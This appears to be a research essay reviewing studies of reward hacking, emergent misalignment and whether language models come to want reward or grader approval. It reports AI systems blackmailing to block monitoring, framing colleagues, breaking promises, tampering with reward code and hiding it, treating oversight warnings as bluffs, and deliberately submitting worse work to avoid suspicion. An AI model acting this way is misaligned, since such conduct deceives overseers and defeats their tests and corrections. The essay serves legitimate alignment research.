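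Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The prompt hinted at these tricks, and in some runs it also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as "aligned behavior" in this case. The scoring code was the same in all runs.

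The researchers then measured misbehaviour in other situations. An automated auditor tested each model in a range of difficult conversations. In one separate test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system for monitoring its thoughts. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat without the reassuring prompt did worse on the combined score than models that had never learned to cheat, while those that had learned to cheat with the prompt scored about the same as models that never had.

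Reward alone can't explain this difference, because both groups got the same reward for the same tricks and both were cheating nearly all the time by the end. Jose and Stastny think pretraining links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, presumably because people who cheat in stories and news reports tend to do other bad things too. Rewarding a trick that the model represents as cheating then also strengthens whatever else it associates with cheaters. If the prompt describes the trick as permitted, the model associates it less with cheaters, so the reward strengthens those other traits less. Earlier learning seems to affect what reward strengthens in a language model, much as the feature sizes did in the coin example.

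The different prompts in this experiment could have changed what the models wrote during training as well as how they understood it, so the two groups did not learn from identical attempts. Jose and Stastny found a benefit from such prompts in their models, but they report that Golechha and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models that group tested. The prompts may also hide misbehaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. If reassuring prompts do this, they change when a model misbehaves more than they change its goals. Reward was still necessary, because runs that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise in misbehaviour.

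Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the reassuring idea in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses and is compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the idea in debate, and approved of its own tricks more than the original model did. But when they trained it to cheat, with no reassuring prompt, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. On the monitoring test, some of the misbehaviour was present before any reward training, but the model was still more misaligned when they excluded that test.

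Documents could influence what the model learned from reward when it had no competing association already. About 19,000 other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, the model cited consequences to justify its moral judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

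Jose and Stastny infer that their documents could create a new association but could not override an old one. That is plausible, since a few hundred million tokens are very little compared with pretraining, but they tested only one model and one set of tasks. They suspect that the documents even strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, much as a parent who keeps telling a child that there is nothing wrong with taking biscuits may suggest that there is.

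### Reasons, principles and stories

Developers would like to use earlier learning to give a model good goals that last. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

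They reached about the same level with a set of conversations one twenty-eighth that size, in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, with no email to send or files to alter. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

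This bears on whether a model has acquired a goal or only a habit. A model that has learned to refuse blackmail in familiar situations is like the rats that kept scratching after the collodion had gone. A model that gives up sabotage after practising advice on other people's problems has applied what it learned to a different kind of situation, as we would expect of a goal. The direct approach did badly by this standard, because it reduced misbehaviour in dilemmas similar to its training examples but did not improve the model on separate audits. Training on advice did improve the model on those audits.

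The documents about Claude's constitution describe a character to the model without giving it any conversations to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories that narrate an AI's reasons and state of mind, many of them about ordinary awkward conversations. These reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Other researchers have found similar effects. In a study described in the monthly roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), discussion of AI in pretraining text increased misalignment, and additional documents about well-behaved AIs cut it from 45% to 9%.

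In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reward training. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because they rewarded the models for harmless behaviour, which the documents had recommended. A better test of whether a goal can last without support from reward is to reward behaviour that conflicts with it. Jose and Stastny's experiment did this, and the documents failed. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game tasks that reward gaming. Jose and Stastny also cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of this kind of early training often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

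Anthropic's researchers have since become less optimistic, or at least more aware of the exceptions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic says it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods did not prevent such incidents.

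The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct form of training generalised poorly, and they got their best results with carefully chosen material on a limited set of tests, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Lindsey was describing what training tends to do across a wider range of behaviour and in much more capable models. I would give Lindsey's statement more weight as a guide to current models. I would give the experiments more weight on the narrower question of whether something other than reward can change what a model does, and they show fairly clearly that it can.

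It is harder to tell how far the model has adopted the new values. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore be able to describe Claude's values accurately but express different ones when asked for its own view.

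## Whether language models want reward

A language model's statements about its own values are weak evidence of what it wants, and its choice between two things it might want is usually better evidence. Philosophers have used an imaginary choice of this kind to ask whether people want anything besides pleasure, and researchers can offer language models a real one.

### Reward without the task

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while a machine made them feel and believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. People who ultimately wanted only pleasure should be eager to plug in, but Nozick expected most people to refuse. The machine offers the pleasure without the novel or the friend, so a refusal suggests that the person wanted the thing itself.

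Alex Turner's test for AI has the same structure. The model must choose between completing its task and getting reward. For example, a coding model might have to choose between writing a working program that its grader will fail and leaving the program broken but getting full marks. Turner calls a model a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward in such cases, whether or not its network explicitly represents reward.

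Philosophers question what people's refusals show, because people may not trust the machine to work or may simply prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in 2010 by asking students to imagine they had always been in such a machine and could now leave. About half wanted to stay. A hedonist can also reply, as with the woman's pill, that people refuse because the thought of accepting is painful now.

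Similar doubts apply to models. A model may not believe the offer, or it may carry on with the task because training has made that a habit. A model that wants reward may also refuse the offer because it thinks its real grader will reward it for refusing. People lack this reason to refuse the experience machine, because nobody grades them on that choice. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, give an example of a model deciding to side with users because it thinks graders will reward that.

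If a model chooses the reward, that isn't conclusive evidence that it wants reward either. It may think the user wants it to choose the reward, or it may want a high score only so that nobody retrains it.

### Cheating on a test and wanting the score

A model that cheats on programming tests may not want reward. Suppose a model can't fix a program, so it writes the expected outputs directly into the code and the tests pass. This is specification gaming. The model may have wanted reward, but it may also have wanted to pass the tests or impress the user, or it may have acted from habit. If it wanted reward itself, it should be just as willing to overwrite the stored score and ignore the program.

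People often call both kinds of behaviour "reward hacking", and Turner blames this for a common misunderstanding. Turner's 2022 argument against reward-seeking was about whether agents come to value the reward signal itself, not whether they would find unintended solutions. But when models began to cheat often, many people concluded that the argument had been wrong.

One way to tell the two apart is to change what earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker might try very hard to make certain tests pass, but would switch its effort to something else if it learned that those tests no longer affected its reward. A model that has only learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" would probably keep doing so, like the rats that went on scratching.

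Some recent cheating is too inventive to be a fixed habit. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. A model that wanted reward would have a reason to find out what the tests were, but so would a model that wanted only to pass them.

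### What "to get higher reward" can mean

Language models often reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions reward. Turner gives four possible explanations for a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward":

- It is speaking loosely, and "reward" just means doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AIs think about reward.
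- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

We can't tell from the sentence alone which of these explanations is true, but they predict different behaviour. A model that is speaking loosely should stop pursuing the score once the score clearly no longer measures success at the task. A model that is repeating a pattern might write the sentence and then act as it would have anyway. A model that wants reward as a means should stop pursuing it when reward would no longer serve its purpose.

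Reading a model's reasoning more closely helps a little in telling whether it wants reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a language model to judge another model's private reasoning about requests from a user who claims to be one of its graders. The judge separately records whether the reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, and shows suspicion of a test. A model that gives the grader as a reason is more likely to be seeking approval than one that merely mentions the grader, but it may want approval only as a means to something else.

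In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked "metagaming" through part of o3's reward training, before the model had any safety training. They use the term for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common in tests of ability and tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one of the alignment tests, it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just reasoning more about everything. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader.

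Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that they could not read the reason for the model's misbehaviour directly from what it wrote. In one example, the model was deciding whether to give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which sounds like reward-seeking. In other cases, its reasoning was so tangled that they couldn't tell whether it thought it was being trained, tested or used.

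Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning. In a programming test that no honest solution could pass, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples before the rest of o3's training and in 58.3% in the released model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better motives or just stopped writing down the old ones. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which happened.

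### Turner's forecast

According to Turner, a published result describing a system that meets three conditions would refute the prediction that ordinary reward training won't produce a reward optimizer by accident. First, across varied tasks, the system must choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. Second, this behaviour must come from standard reward training, with no instruction to maximise reward and no examples to imitate. Third, the system must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them.

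The last condition makes the forecast harder to refute, because the forecast could hold even if models did want reward. A model that accepted every reward it was offered but never tampered with anything would fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer without proving the forecast wrong.

Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a language model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering the user to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner says the model did this in 8 of 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues counted 45 attempts in 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, a count close to Turner's, the model also tried to cover its tracks.

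Both figures are far too low for a model that wanted reward and understood its opportunity. Still, a model without the special training made no such attempts in 100,000 trials, so learning milder forms of gaming had led the trained model to do something it had never been rewarded for. The experiment also used an older model, from 2024, which may often have failed to see that editing the code would raise its reward. A more capable model might see this every time.

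Researchers have also deliberately trained a model to have this kind of goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model documents about invented flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it knew only from the documents, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. A general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain this, but a collection of separate habits would not. Because the training was deliberate, the result has no bearing on Turner's forecast, but it shows that a language model can have such an aim and apply it to new cases.

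### An even number or a reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler choice. The model is told to give one kind of number, such as an even one, but the prompt also contains a tag hinting that an odd number will get the reward. The experimenters gave this task to the released o3 and to two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, before any safety training. Across many wordings of the instructions, the later checkpoint followed the hint more often than the earlier one or the released o3.

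The later checkpoint followed the hint when the tag referred to a reward, score or grade, but not when it referred to a cost or loss, so it wasn't responding to just any prominent label. It also followed a hint written in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone. When told that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, the model did so less often but didn't stop. In one variant, the prompt warned that a human would review the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user, and the model sometimes decided this was a bluff.

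This comes close to Turner's choice, because the model must choose between the number that completes the task and the number that gets the reward. But the stakes are tiny, and the model may think a strange tag in the prompt is part of a puzzle the user wants solved. The explicit warnings make this less likely, although a model that suspects a bluff may also suspect that the warnings are part of the puzzle.

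A commenter on the post argued that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would follow the hint so openly. A schemer, or a model that mainly wanted to be released, would have hidden its interest in reward. The reply was that the model had little to lose, since developers were unlikely to carry out expensive retraining over an odd number. Pursuing reward directly had also worked well during this part of training, so a model that wanted something else might have come to rely on doing so without thinking each time about why. This reply seems right. The experiment gives some evidence that training made o3 more strongly motivated by reward, but it doesn't show whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake.

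The increase also doesn't appear in every test of this kind. Højmark and colleagues gave an early and a late o3 checkpoint five tests that involved preferences or rewards stated in the prompt or hidden in the model's files. The early checkpoint sided with the grader more in two tests, the late one in two others, and they were about equal in the fifth.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

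Recent models often suspect that they are being tested and act on what they think the tester wants, which weakens any test that offers them an obvious choice. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. These figures fell to −9 and −5 when the researchers added a short tag that makes models think about the purpose of the task.

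To change what a model believes about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt, they therefore trained copies of the model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one experiment, half the documents for one copy said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, and the other half said that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The documents for a second copy swapped the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

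The documents need to describe a conflict between the two parties' preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preferences, and the models inferred what the others wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership must want the law followed, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that wanted only to please users could follow a grader's preference as evidence of what users like.

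The main honesty test is a programming task that the model can finish only with a certain editing tool. To get permission to use the tool, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
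| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The odds in the last column are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of not breaking it. For the late checkpoint, they are about 6.7 when it believes the grader rewards finishing and about 0.1 when it believes the grader rewards honesty. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify records.

The 9% rate is more informative than the 87% rate. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time had learned that the grader rewards honesty but that OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished. A model that simply liked finishing tasks, or that did what it thought its developers wanted, should have kept breaking its promise.

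Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Using four checkpoints and fourteen kinds of programming task, they set the grader's preferred style against the style called for by users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average, the models increasingly chose the grader's style as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear in short programming exercises but mixed in some of the longer tasks.

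Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, which they learned to pass by rewriting the tests. This raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a habit of rewriting tests can't explain why they began to use the kind of loop the grader supposedly preferred.

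### Whether following the grader means wanting reward

These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary reward training can make a language model care about its grader. One weakness is that the o3 checkpoints hardly ever mentioned the other parties in their reasoning, so they may have followed the grader's preference because it was the only one they recalled, rather than choosing it over the others. Højmark and colleagues reply that what a model recalls may reflect what it cares about. They tested the model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership by asking it what each party in its documents preferred. It answered correctly 99% of the time about the leadership but only 31% of the time about European law. In 18% of its answers about the law, it recalled the law's preference and then gave the leadership's instead.

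This is a reasonable reply, since people also remember best what matters to them. But reward training might teach a model that facts about graders are useful without making it want the graders' approval, just as a tennis player learns to notice the wind without wanting it to blow.

Another limitation is that the experiments never offered reward for an unfinished task. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the program, and code with the "wrong" quotation marks still works. The models had to choose between satisfying the grader and either being honest or following somebody else's taste, which is not quite the choice Turner has in mind. Højmark and colleagues' measure also counts models that want approval only as a means, and their evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single training run.

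Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic has found inside its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The model was therefore using the representation, but it may not have wanted the grader's approval, just as the CoinRun agent tracked enemies without wanting them.

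Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its score on that task might have submitted the correct answers if it thought it could get away with it. Claude Mythos Preview may have given up some accuracy because it expected to lose the whole score if someone noticed, or because it had reasons beyond the score to avoid attention.

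In January 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research wrote that signs of "reward-seeking variants" were already appearing in some models. Turner described the behavior people had observed in 2025 models as basically pure specification gaming. They disagree partly because they use different definitions. Mallen counts a model as a reward-seeker if it wants something very close to reward, such as doing well by the training criteria. Turner asks whether a model values the reward signal itself.

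By Mallen's definition, the late o3 checkpoint looks much like a reward-seeker. "Pure specification gaming" no longer describes the evidence well, since the model adapted to new beliefs about its grader even when it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite. These experiments do not refute Turner's forecast, though, because none of them found a model that reliably gave up its task for reward and tampered with the reward signal. The clearest results also come from an unreleased version of o3, and the released model followed the reward hint less often.

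A model might also want reward only in some situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could rely on its sense of what pleases users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. OpenAI found metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, far below the rates in its alignment tests. Unless the model was hiding such reasoning, it rarely thought about graders in everyday use. If a model's interest in reward does vary this way, the question of whether it wants reward may have no simple yes-or-no answer.

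### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive test would have to compare how often a model leaves tasks undone when that brings reward with how often it does so when only finishing them brings reward. Suppose a model leaves 75% of its tasks undone in the first case, which is above Turner's 70%. If it leaves just as many undone in the second, it tends to leave tasks undone regardless of reward. The experimenters would also need to vary the amount of reward, since a model that gives up an afternoon's work for an enormous reward may still care about the work.

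The tasks would have to vary, and at least some of the routes to reward would have to be new to the model, so that old habits couldn't produce the result. The model would also have to know what the user wanted. Experimenters could check this by asking separate copies of the model, because asking the copy that is about to choose might reveal the purpose of the test.

Making the offer believable is probably the hardest part. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty with their models, or train a model to believe them, but acknowledges that both might fail. Making the reward real, by having the training program use it to update the model, would help. But the update would reinforce whatever the model had just chosen, so a model that accepted the first offer would be more likely to accept the next. The experimenters could avoid this by giving each copy of the model a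 single choice, carrying out the promised update, and using a fresh copy for the next trial.

Researchers could adapt Mallen's honest test to learn whether the model wants reward for its own sake. They would truthfully tell each copy that if it takes the reward, they will delete that copy and train its successors not to take it. A model that wants reward for its own sake should still take the reward, if it cares about the reward for this task and not about rewards it might get later.

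If a model passed all these tests, the content claim would be true of it, but its desire might still have come from stories about AIs that crave reward. Turner's experiment with a model that had never read about AI could check this. But such a model might not understand the offer until someone explained reward to it, and the explanation would have to avoid suggesting that reward is desirable.
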